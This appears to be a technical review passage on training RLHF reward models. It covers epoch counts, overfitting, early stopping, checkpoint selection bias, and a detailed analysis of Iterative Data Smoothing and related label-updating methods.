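They trained their LoRA reward models with a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16. They stopped at two epochs because the loss on a held-out 1% of the training data leveled off during the second and didn't improve in the third. This is the most direct published counterexample to OpenAI's finding, since it concerns held-out loss and not only accuracy. It suggests that a reward model with fewer trainable weights can go over its data twice without its held-out loss getting worse. Some of the leveling off may reflect the cosine schedule, which slows all change toward the end of a run.

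When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights, they used one epoch, a learning rate of 0.000002 and batches of 512. They explained that full training is more prone to overfitting, but they didn't publish a two-epoch run for comparison. On 400,000 comparisons, their LoRA recipe of two epochs with batches of 16 takes 50,000 steps, while one epoch with batches of 512 takes about 780. We therefore can't determine from their results how much of the difference comes from LoRA.

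### Implicit reward models

If the Bradley–Terry loss were enough to cause overfitting in a second epoch, direct preference optimization (DPO) should suffer from it too, because it applies the same loss directly to a policy. The reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy during training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a constant. A response earns a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Lin and colleagues measured how often this reward ranked held-out UltraFeedback comparisons correctly. The table averages their results for β = 0.03 and β = 0.1:

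| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| 0.000005 | 80.0% | 80.1% | 78.9% |

The best single result was 80.5% held-out accuracy, after two epochs at the lower learning rate, followed by 80.4% after three. At the higher rate, the second epoch barely raised accuracy and the third lowered it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had also found that two epochs worked best for DPO.

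DPO may need longer training because β is small. To reach a margin of 1 when β is 0.03, training has to shift the two responses' log probabilities apart by about 33. An ordinary reward model can reach the same margin by adjusting its head and final internal states. The sweep doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the three-epoch run that did well had the larger β.

A simpler explanation is that developers usually run DPO at lower learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the ordinary Gemma-7B reward model also trained for a second epoch without losing held-out accuracy. The loss can therefore contribute to overfitting by rewarding ever larger margins, but how soon overfitting appears depends on how fast the rest of training changes the model.

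Lin and colleagues selected ordinary and implicit reward models by their accuracy on UltraFeedback, then tested them on other datasets. The ordinary models did better in more than 90% of those comparisons, although the two kinds had been about equal on familiar data. The implicit models had trained for two epochs and the ordinary ones for one, which may have contributed to the gap, though the more obvious difference is the method.

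### New labels on old responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests repetition differently. Its annotators rated each response and also compared the two responses to each prompt, so the same texts have two kinds of label. Wang and colleagues first trained a regression reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, then initialized a Bradley–Terry model from it.

By the end of the second stage, the network had trained on the same responses three times, twice with ratings and once with preferences. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for a Bradley–Terry model that started from the original Llama model. Repeating the text evidently did no harm overall when the labels added new information. But the plain Bradley–Terry stage didn't improve on the regression model it started from, which had scored 93.0%. A version of the loss that gave more weight to strong preferences raised accuracy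 to 93.7%.

The best learning rate for the plain Bradley–Terry model was 0.000003 when training started from Llama, but 0.000001 for every version of the loss when training started from the regression model. A network that has already learned most of the task needs smaller steps, and a reward model entering its second epoch is in a similar position.

### Generative reward models

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they judge a response. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained both this kind and the usual kind on data from a method they call reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They used a language model to extract principles, such as clarity or accuracy of information, from people's written comments on responses, along with a yes or no for whether the response met each one. They kept only the principles on which the annotators'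 comments agreed, which reduced the data from 1.2 million to about 33,000 training samples.

Their scalar model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and answers in one word. Its score is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The generative model produces the same kind of score after reasoning through the question. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right answer.

They trained the generative model for three epochs and all the scalar models for one. Each step used 128 prompts, so an epoch took about 258 steps. The best generative checkpoint came at step 170, about two-thirds of the way through the first epoch. Further training produced no better checkpoint, so this run doesn't show that generative reward models benefit from more epochs.

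A generative model might still cope better with repetition, because it writes fresh reasoning every time a prompt comes up and a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. But its final answer is a yes or a no, which is as easy to memorize as a preference label.

The one-epoch limit on the scalar models isn't strong evidence either. The researchers trained their Bradley–Terry model for one epoch because earlier work, including *Iterative Data Smoothing*, had found overfitting, and they did not test a second epoch. They also trained the yes-or-no scalar model for one epoch to keep the comparison fair. Its best checkpoint was at step 256, near the very end of the run, so its accuracy may still have been rising when training stopped.

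### Recipes since 2024

Some developers now train reward models for one epoch and others for two. Malik and colleagues list four projects from 2024 that got strong results with two or more epochs, including the first Skywork-Reward models, but note that developers of recent multi-epoch recipes did not publish tests of that choice. The settings below come from projects that explained their reasons or compared alternatives.

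| Reward model | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Basis for the number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 1 | 0.000005 | Best held-out accuracy in a sweep |
| Lin and colleagues, implicit (DPO) | 2 | 0.000001 | Best held-out accuracy in a sweep |
| Yang and colleagues, LoRA | 2 | 0.00001 | Held-out loss leveled off |
| Yang and colleagues, all weights | 1 | 0.000002 | Concern about overfitting |
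| Malik and colleagues, Tulu 3 8B on Tulu data | 2 | 0.000003 | Best RewardBench 2 score |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B on both collections | 1 | 0.000003 | Best RewardBench 2 score |
| *RLBFF*, Bradley–Terry, 70B | 1 | 0.000001 | Earlier reports of overfitting |
| *RLBFF*, generative, 32B | 3, best checkpoint in the first | 0.000002 | Checkpoint comparison |

Training length matters less than the data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the RewardBench 2 results with 84.1, while the best 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 72.8. In their published comparisons, training for a second epoch never added as much as four points, so a difference in training length is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 11 points.

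## Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Because the best number of epochs varies with the data and the learning rate, a developer can let held-out comparisons decide when training should end. This is early stopping, and it usually works as follows:

1. Before training, reserve some comparisons as a validation set.
2. Every so many gradient steps, save a checkpoint and measure its loss or accuracy on the validation set.
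3. Keep the checkpoint with the best result so far.
4. Stop after a set number of evaluations without a new best. That number is the patience.

Stopping at the first bad result would often end training too soon. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is still rising by 0.3 points between evaluations, and chance shifts the measured difference by about 1 point, which is realistic with 1,000 validation comparisons. The next result will be worse than the last about 38% of the time. Waiting longer for an improvement before stopping, known as using more patience, mainly uses more computation, since the developer keeps the best checkpoint anyway. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes an extreme setting of up to 600 epochs of training with a patience of 30 epochs.

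Singhal and colleagues trained their reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising. They knew that earlier work favored one epoch, but their models took longer to converge on some altered versions of the data.

### One epoch as a fixed budget

A developer who always trains for one epoch needs no validation set to decide when to stop, so every comparison can go into training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a 13-billion-parameter reward model for summaries reached 67.2% accuracy with 1,000 training comparisons and 73.4% with 5,000, a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling. On that trend, reserving a tenth of the data for validation would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points, which could cancel a small gain from better stopping. A developer who reserves data can recover the loss by retraining on all of it for the chosen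 length, but that takes another run.

A one-epoch run also lets researchers check progress without extra computation, because a running average of the training loss serves as a held-out loss as long as no response repeats.

Developers with plenty of data can train longer without repeating any of it. *Command A* reports that after its reward models collapsed on a second epoch, Cohere trained in two stages on different data. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality samples that an ensemble of reward models had relabeled, and the second used about 350,000 high-quality samples.

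### Stopping on loss or on accuracy

Held-out loss can rise while accuracy holds steady or improves, because margins keep growing. Selecting a checkpoint by loss will therefore often give an earlier one than selecting by accuracy.

In supervised fine-tuning, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can be much less accurate than the best checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports on language models trained to imitate a stronger model's work as an agent. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 6.7 points. The gap is probably smaller for reward models, because their loss and accuracy are both computed from the same preference labels.

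Whether accuracy or loss is the better measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only their order, so accuracy matters more. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Loss has the advantage of changing smoothly. If a pair's margin falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the pair goes from right to wrong, but its loss rises by only 0.1.

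A developer can combine the two by dividing each checkpoint's scores by the constant that minimizes its validation loss, then comparing the resulting losses. This way, a checkpoint is not rejected just because it is overconfident.

### Keeping related responses together

The validation set can detect overfitting only if the model hasn't trained on the same responses. Suppose a labeler ranks nine responses, which gives 36 comparisons, and a developer puts a random tenth of all comparisons in the validation set. Each response in a validation comparison also belongs to seven other comparisons, so it will almost certainly appear in training too. The training labels may even imply the validation label. For example, if A beat C and C beat B in training, then A must rank above B.

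This leakage inflates the accuracy figure and also interferes with early stopping. The model's accuracy on the leaked comparisons keeps rising as it memorizes its training responses, so training continues when it should stop.

Splitting the data by prompt keeps all of a prompt's responses in the same split. Splitting by user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also keeps together near-identical prompts from the same person. For a similar reason, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) keeps all variants of a mathematics question in the same split.

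Leakage can also affect later tests of the policy. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes policies trained against one set of reward models and scored by a second set, whose training data overlapped only slightly with that of the first.

Even with a clean split, comparisons from the same prompt are not independent evidence. Twenty-eight rankings of nine responses give 1,008 comparisons, but they provide much less information about new prompts than 1,008 comparisons from separate prompts would.

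### Checkpoints from the middle of a schedule

A cosine schedule puts intermediate checkpoints at a disadvantage. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, 2024) trained reward models on about 5,000 human comparisons, adding critiques by other language models to the responses. They trained for one epoch, or 155 steps with batches of 32, because they found longer training caused overfitting. For their 35-billion-parameter models, the learning rate rose for 32 steps and then fell along a cosine to 10% of its peak.

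At step 100 of this schedule, the learning rate is still at 48% of its peak, whereas a run planned to last 100 steps would have finished at 10%. A high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate from batch to batch, and lowering it towards the end lets them settle. The step-100 checkpoint will therefore probably do worse than a complete 100-step run. For the same reason, checkpoints near the end of a run have an advantage, which can hide mild overfitting.

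One solution is to use early stopping only to find a good training length, then train again with a learning-rate schedule that ends there. The new run may need a higher peak rate. With cosine decay to zero and the same peak, the learning rates in a one-epoch run add up to about 40% less than those in the first epoch of a two-epoch run.

Comparing complete runs of different lengths avoids the problem. Nvidia tried longer training schedules for the 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* and got the best results from a single epoch, with a learning rate of 0.000002 and batches of 256.

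### How precise the measurements are

If a reward model has a true accuracy of a, its measured accuracy on n independent comparisons has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a) / n)

At 70% accuracy with 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.21 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The measured accuracy will be within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

Choosing between two checkpoints is somewhat easier, because both are scored on the same validation set and only the comparisons they disagree on affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on a share d of the n comparisons and are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d / n). The last column assumes that they disagree on 10%.

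| Validation comparisons | Example | Standard error at 70% accuracy | Standard error of the difference between two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Ye and colleagues, learning rate | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 | Scheurer and colleagues, tuning | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | Scheurer and colleagues, checkpoint choice | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |
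| 4,000 | | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | Singhal and colleagues, technical answers | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

If two checkpoints score 70.0% and 70.5% on 1,000 comparisons, the gap is only five comparisons. If the checkpoints disagree on 100 and are equally good, a gap at least this large will appear about 60% of the time. For half a point to equal two standard errors, the validation set would need about 16,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as Nvidia had for training its HelpSteer2 reward models.

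Ye and colleagues had a validation set of only 195 comparisons. Their reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were sensitive to training settings, so they used the set to choose among three learning rates for those models, but not to decide when to stop training. With so few comparisons, researchers can detect a learning rate that fails badly but can't reliably tell which of two neighboring checkpoints is better.

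Scheurer and colleagues also fine-tuned two reward models from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same human preferences. One model picked the better of two summaries, and early stopping selected one epoch of training for it. The other judged whether a single summary was excellent, and early stopping selected four epochs. The format may have changed how long training should last, but they tuned these models on 200 development examples, so chance could also have produced much of the difference.

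### Why the winning checkpoint looks better than it is

The checkpoint with the highest validation score is likely to have done better on that validation set partly by chance. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if each checkpoint's score is unbiased before the choice.

Scheurer and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter reward models for ten epochs, kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation split, and reported accuracy on the 500 comparisons in that same split. If they had ten equally good checkpoints to choose from, and any two disagreed on 10% of the comparisons, the sampling error specific to each checkpoint would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint's reported accuracy would be about 1.5 points too high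 on average.

Their three types of reward model scored 71.8%, 72.6% and 73.4%, a range of 1.6 points. All three went through the same selection, so the bias affects their scores more than the differences between them. The three models scored between three and six points lower on the development examples, but this may be because those examples were harder rather than because of the bias. An earlier OpenAI reward model, which nobody had selected on either set, showed a similar gap, scoring 58.0% on the development examples and 63.8% on the others.

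Chang and colleagues measured selection bias in 75 supervised fine-tuning runs. They repeatedly split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and tested it on the other. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the rest.

They also chose checkpoints using about 300 separate validation examples. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers gave no clear gain over the final checkpoint, while choosing by validation loss did 0.7 points worse. Early stopping helps more when a reward model deteriorates sharply in later epochs. If the checkpoints are all within a point of each other, a choice based on a small validation set may depend more on chance than on real differences between them.

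A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint, but it can't improve the choice. Comparing fewer candidates helps improve it. By the same calculation, the expected bias is about 0.6 points with only two equally good candidates, such as complete runs of one and two epochs.

### Stopping without clean labels

Researchers who corrupt labels on purpose can keep a clean validation set, as in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Developers who rely on human comparisons usually have the same kind of noise in both splits. Random mistakes do less harm here than one might expect. If a share e of the validation labels is wrong at random, then

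measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The better checkpoint still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks. At an error rate of 16%, a true difference of 1 point appears as 0.68 points, and detecting it takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons.

Systematic mistakes by labelers are worse. If they tend to prefer long answers, for example, the validation set will favor a checkpoint that has learned the same bias. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that developers generally can't use noisy feedback alone to work out how error rates vary across samples, so its method assumes a small set of clean labels.

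*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes a stopping rule called Label Wave that needs no validation set. It counts the training examples whose predictions change between evaluations, smooths the counts with a moving average, and stops training at the first low point. Predictions change less often while a network learns general patterns. When it starts fitting wrong labels, they change more often again, even on examples with correct labels.

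Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-18, an image classifier. For a reward model, the prediction would be which response scores higher. Measuring once per epoch would be too infrequent to find a peak near the end of the first epoch, so a developer would have to measure every few dozen steps, perhaps on a fixed sample of the training data to save computation. A falling learning rate also makes predictions more stable, which could hide the signal.

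Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, used only the training loss to decide when to stop training reward models for simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. They retrained the reward model as new feedback arrived, so no fixed number of epochs suited every round. They stopped training once the loss had changed by less than 10% on three steps in a row.

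The same rule could stop a language-model reward model after only a few steps. The model's scores often start nearly equal, which keeps the loss close to 0.69 while the learning rate warms up. Averaging the loss over more steps would fix that, but a rule of this kind still couldn't detect reward overfitting, because the training loss keeps falling throughout.

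## Iterative data smoothing

Early stopping ends training before a reward model has memorized too many of its labels. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to keep training instead. After each epoch, their method, IDS, replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's own prediction. The model then trains on these softer labels, which it can fit without memorizing as much. IDS did well in small experiments with synthetic labels, but few developers seem to have adopted it.

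### The algorithm

IDS starts with ordinary hard labels. Let y be the label for a comparison, with 1 meaning that the first response won and 0 that the second did. If m is the first response's score minus the second's, each epoch has two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels with the loss −[y · log σ(m) + (1 − y) · log σ(−m)].
2. Use the updated model to calculate the probability p = σ(m) that the first response wins, and change the label:

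new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · p

β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how far the labels move. When y is 1, the loss in step 1 is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The labels don't change until the first epoch ends, so training for one epoch with IDS is identical to ordinary training.

Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 for language models. The table shows what happens to the label of a recorded winner, the response that the labeler preferred, if the model's prediction stays fixed:

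| Probability the model gives the recorded winner | Label in epoch 1 | Label in epoch 2 | Label in epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.909 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.636 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.545 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.363 |

By the third epoch, the labeler's choice makes up only 9% of the label (0.3²), and the model's predictions make up the rest. In the last row, the label has fallen below 0.5, so it favors the response the labeler rejected. Two updates reverse the label whenever the model gives the recorded winner a probability below about 0.45.

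Soft labels also weaken each comparison's push on its margin. The push is 1 − p with a hard label and y − p with a soft one. Each label update removes 70% of the push, whatever the value of p. If the predicted probability for the recorded winner stays at 0.6, the push falls from 0.4 in the first epoch to 0.12 in the second and 0.036 in the third.

In the second step, the model scores all the training responses again, which adds roughly a third to the computation for an epoch. Rankings are easy to handle if the developer splits them into pairs and gives each pair its own soft label. Zhu and colleagues also considered soft labels for whole rankings, but a consistent version needs a label for every possible order, which is impractical for long rankings.

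### Corrected labels and confirmed mistakes

Suppose a labeler accidentally picked a response that dodges the question. After one epoch, the reward model has learned from other comparisons that people prefer responses that answer the question, so it gives the labeler's pick a probability of only 0.3. Ordinary training would keep pushing that probability up with a strength of 0.7 until the model memorized something peculiar to that comparison. Under IDS, the push drops to 0.21 in the second epoch and 0.063 in the third, so the model is much less likely to memorize the mistake.

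Even after the label falls to 0.363, the comparison still pushes the model slightly toward the recorded winner, because the label is higher than the prediction of 0.3. IDS therefore corrects labeling errors mostly by weakening their influence on training. It trains the model against the labeler's choice only if the prediction later rises above the label.

That can happen when the labeler was right and the model was wrong. Suppose that during the third epoch, learning from other comparisons raises the model's probability for the recorded winner from 0.3 to 0.5. The original label would now push the probability up with a strength of 0.5. The updated label of 0.363 instead pushes it down with a strength of 0.137, so the model's earlier mistake, which lowered the label, slows the correction.

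Suppose that 16% of labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, and that the model orders 20% of pairs wrongly, independently of the labelers. The model and the labels would then disagree on 29.6% of comparisons, and the model would be wrong in 57% of those cases. Replacing every label with the model's prediction would raise the error rate from 16% to 20%. IDS changes the labels less drastically because it uses probabilities, but these still need to be well calibrated, so that predictions of 0.3 come true about 30% of the time.

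The end of the first epoch is a good time to start updating the labels, because a model that has trained on each comparison only once has had little chance to become overconfident. But if the model has already memorized a wrong label and gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.9, the label only falls to 0.93 and remains wrong. IDS would therefore help little when a developer splits rankings into pairs and shuffles them, because that can cause memorization within the first epoch.

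### Two speeds

Zhu and colleagues explain IDS with the same bandit that they used to explain overfitting. Each pair's margin changes at a speed proportional to the learning rate α times the pair's share of the data, while every label moves at speed β. The argument requires β to lie between the speeds for rare and common pairs:

α · (share of a rare pair) ≪ β ≪ α · (share of a common pair)

The margin of a common pair reaches the right value while its labels are still close to 0 and 1. For a rare pair, the model initially predicts 0.5 because all scores start equal, and the label moves toward that prediction before the margin has time to grow. Once the label and the prediction are both 0.5, the comparison no longer changes the scores. Rare pairs therefore keep margins near zero, whichever option won.

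Theorem 3.3 makes the first half of this argument precise by treating training as continuous. Let d be the margin of option A over option B, n the number of times labelers compared them, and μ the share of those comparisons that A won. The equations simplify to

rate of change of d = αn · [μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y) − σ(d)]

rate of change of y = β · [σ(d) − y]

with d = 0 and y = 1 at the start. While y stays near 1, the first bracket is close to μ − σ(d), so the model's prediction σ(d) moves toward the observed win rate μ. The theorem states that if training lasts for a time T with βT ≤ ε ≪ 1 ≪ αnT, then

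|σ(d) − μ| ≤ max(2(1 − exp(−ε)), exp(−μ(1 − μ)αnT))

If A wins 73.1% of the time, βT is 0.01 and αnT is 20, both terms are about 0.02, so the prediction is within two percentage points of the win rate. These values require the margin to move 2,000 times as fast as the label.

The language-model experiments were far outside this regime. They used β = 0.7, so βT is already 0.7 after one update, and the bound is 1.007. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The example that Zhu and colleagues give after the theorem uses β = 1/(nT²), which is 0.0001 for 100 comparisons and T = 10.

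In text, a "common" comparison has to mean one that shares features with many others, which largely determine the model's prediction for it after the first epoch. The prediction for an unfamiliar comparison stays near 0.5, so its label falls to 0.65 and then 0.545. The two-speed argument gives a reasonable intuition for why IDS might work on text, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

### Where the labels settle

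The same equations have only one stationary point, a state in which nothing changes any more, at d = 0 and y = 1/2. A common pair first learns the right margin and then slowly loses it. If y falls to 0.731 in the example, μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y) falls from 0.731 to 0.607, which lowers the prediction and then y again. Theorem B.1 extends the result to the whole bandit, where the only stationary point gives every option the same score, even with unlimited data. By this account, IDS also depends on stopping in time, because training for too long would make all the scores equal.

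The collapse seems to come from a simplification, however. The equations use one shared label for each pair, so that as the label of A's wins falls to 0.731, the label of A's losses rises only to 0.269. In the algorithm itself, every comparison has its own label, and the second step moves all of them toward the same prediction that A will win. The average label then starts at μ and moves toward the prediction, while the prediction moves toward the average label. Because their speeds have a fixed ratio, we can calculate where they meet:

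σ(d) + (β / αn) · d = μ

For a common pair with β/αn = 0.01 and a win rate of 73.1%, the margin settles at 0.95, close to the true value of 1. For a separate pair that labelers compared once, with 1,000 times less data, β/αn is 10 and the winner's margin settles at 0.05, whereas ordinary training would push it toward infinity. The same equation gives the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared margin, so for an isolated pair, IDS behaves like a penalty on large margins that has the most effect where data are scarce. IDS needn't collapse, which fits the experiments, where the loss fell until it leveled off.

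Zhu and colleagues also designed a second version with a better theoretical limit. It leaves the labels alone and multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight:

weight = max(2c − 1, 0)

The confidence c starts at 1 and moves toward the model's prediction by the same rule as the labels. A confidence of 0.72 gives a weight of 0.44, and a confidence below 0.5 removes the comparison from training. Theorem B.1 shows that this version has a stationary point at the true differences in reward. But in preliminary experiments it did worse than the first version and overfit.

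One likely reason is that the surviving comparisons keep their hard labels. If c measures confidence in the recorded winner, training drops the comparisons that the model gets wrong. The rest all agree with the model's ranking, and nothing limits how large their margins grow.

### The simulated bandit

The first experiment used 60 comparisons among either 10 or 20 options, with the lopsided coverage described earlier. The learning rate was 0.01 and β was 0.001. If a pair makes up nearly all the data, its margin moves at about 0.01, while the margin of a pair that appears once in 60 comparisons moves at about 0.00017. The labels move at about 0.001, which is between these two speeds, as the theory requires.

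Ordinary maximum likelihood and pessimistic maximum likelihood both overfit, while the test loss under IDS fell until it converged. Zhu and colleagues then calculated the best policy at different strengths of the KL penalty. As they weakened the penalty, the IDS policy reached the highest possible reward, whereas the other two overoptimized.

The simulation averaged the test loss over all pairs of options, which apparently gives a rare pair as much weight as a common one. This makes this kind of overfitting easier to see than in ordinary held-out data, where rare pairs barely affect the loss. The simulation also used a single random seed, because the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons the sample contains. With another seed, the rare options might not have won their comparisons, and the other methods might have chosen the best option too.

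### Reward models with up to 3 billion parameters

The main experiment used prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. Zhu and colleagues treated an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. For each pair of responses, they drew a label at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability computed from that model's scores. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels, using batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001.

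Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, and it lost accuracy as well as calibration. Under IDS, the held-out loss kept falling until it converged. The larger reward models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because their predictions made better labels.

On TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier work, accuracy barely dropped with ordinary training, and the gap between the two methods was small. How much IDS can help evidently depends on the dataset.

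The smooth improvement under IDS may come partly from restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch. Zhu and colleagues found this helpful because a bad set of updated labels could otherwise damage the model. With this safeguard, a run can't end an epoch with a higher validation loss than it had before. The loss rose under ordinary training, which suggests that those runs didn't restore checkpoints. But restoring checkpoints can't by itself lower the loss further, so the continued improvement is still evidence for IDS. Zhu and colleagues selected checkpoints on a validation set and plotted the loss on a separate test set, which avoids selection bias in the plotted results.

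A lower learning rate might also have produced some of the benefit. With plain gradient descent, the second epoch of IDS starts exactly like an ordinary second epoch at 30% of the learning rate, because the gradients are 70% smaller. If predictions stayed fixed, all the epochs after the first would together add only about 43% of one ordinary epoch (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on). Adam would largely cancel this effect by rescaling the gradients, so the benefit would then have to come from targets so close to the predictions that a few steps reach them and the gradient reverses if training overshoots. Training on the original labels and cutting the learning rate by 70% after each epoch would help to separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues did not report such a run.

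The synthetic labels probably gave IDS an advantage too. Their noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so every comparison had an ideal soft label. With human labels, if a reward model learned a bias toward longer answers in its first epoch, IDS would shift the labels toward longer answers even in comparisons where people had chosen the shorter one.

### Policies trained against the scores

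Zhu and colleagues next trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO against each reward model and scored its responses with the 6-billion-parameter model. The true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models but kept rising with IDS reward models. On TL;DR, the policies' true rewards also differed clearly, even though the reward models had differed only slightly in held-out loss and accuracy.

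The comparison used the reward model checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for each method, so it tested IDS against ordinary training with early stopping. This makes it more relevant to developers than the loss curves, because developers can avoid the rising part of an ordinary loss curve by stopping training early. IDS still led to better policies.

The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. If the policy made a response 1,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model, the penalty lowered its reward by only about 0.007. The policy could therefore drift far from the reward models' training responses, which made overoptimization easy to provoke. With a stronger penalty, the advantage of IDS might be smaller. The policy was also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might exploit different weaknesses in a reward model.

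### Distillation and an earlier version for images

IDS resembles knowledge distillation, in which a student model trains on the soft predictions of a teacher. Distillation can help even when the student and teacher have the same size and design, because soft labels carry more information than hard ones. In some versions, each student becomes the teacher of the next. IDS instead keeps training a single model on labels that it has helped revise.

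*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes the effect of repeatedly retraining a model on its own predictions. Each round reduces the number of basic patterns that the model can combine into a solution. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but further rounds cause underfitting. The analysis covers regression with an explicit penalty on complexity, so it doesn't directly describe reward models, but it gives another reason to be careful about updating labels many times.

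*Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) had already applied almost the same rule as IDS to noisy image labels, with much slower settings. The method left the labels unchanged for 60 epochs, since early predictions are unreliable, and then moved each label 10% of the way toward the prediction after every epoch. After ten such updates, the original label still has a weight of 35%, slightly more than it keeps after one IDS update with β = 0.7. The method also gave less weight to images whose labels had become uncertain.

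With 40% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 dataset randomly reassigned, their network reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training with early stopping. The method could do worse than ordinary training when the network was about a tenth of the usual size, because the smaller network's predictions were too poor to improve the labels. This agrees with the larger gains that Zhu and colleagues saw in larger reward models. But a reward model that overfits in its second epoch can't train for 60 epochs before first updating the labels, as an image classifier can.

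### Later ways of updating labels

The closest successor to IDS comes from Rashidinejad and Tian. Their method, POWER-DL, trains a policy directly on comparisons and updates the labels as it goes. They worked backward from the gradient. For each pair, they calculate the "stationary label" that would make the gradient zero, then move the current label part of the way toward it:

stationary label = (σ(d) − share of losses) / (share of wins − share of losses)

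When a comparison appears only once, the share of wins is 1 and the stationary label is the model's prediction, so the update is the same as in IDS. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that the model's preferences converge to the observed win rate on common pairs and stay close to the starting model's preferences on rare pairs. They argue that IDS lacks this guarantee, because in its theory the model ends up indifferent on rare pairs even if the starting model already ranked them well. That criticism applies to the shared-label equations, but if every comparison keeps its own label, the average label in IDS follows their equations and the guarantee also holds for IDS.

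Their experiments are the best evidence so far that updating labels helps at a larger scale. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with and without the label updates, then measured how often a judge preferred the responses to those of GPT-4-Turbo on two benchmarks:

| Comparisons and starting model | AlpacaEval 2 without updates | AlpacaEval 2 with updates | Arena-Hard without updates | Arena-Hard with updates |
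|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 29.6% | 31.5% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 43.5% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 23.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 46.9% | 49.0% | 38.0% | 41.5% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length. The updates improved scores in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. But these models had no separate reward model, so the results don't show whether the updates would keep a reward model from overfitting in a second epoch.

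Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, addressed a different weakness of IDS, which is that the labeler's choice loses almost all its influence after a few updates. They treat the choice as permanent evidence from an annotator with reliability η, the probability that the annotator's labels are correct. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

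w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

The procedure uses w as the soft label and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels. When p is 0.3 and η is 0.9, w is 0.79, so the label still favors the recorded winner. Under IDS, the label would be 0.363 after two updates. Using w reverses the label only if p falls below 1 − η, so reversing a reliable annotator's label takes much stronger disagreement. Adding this procedure to four methods that train policies directly on comparisons improved their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0 points.

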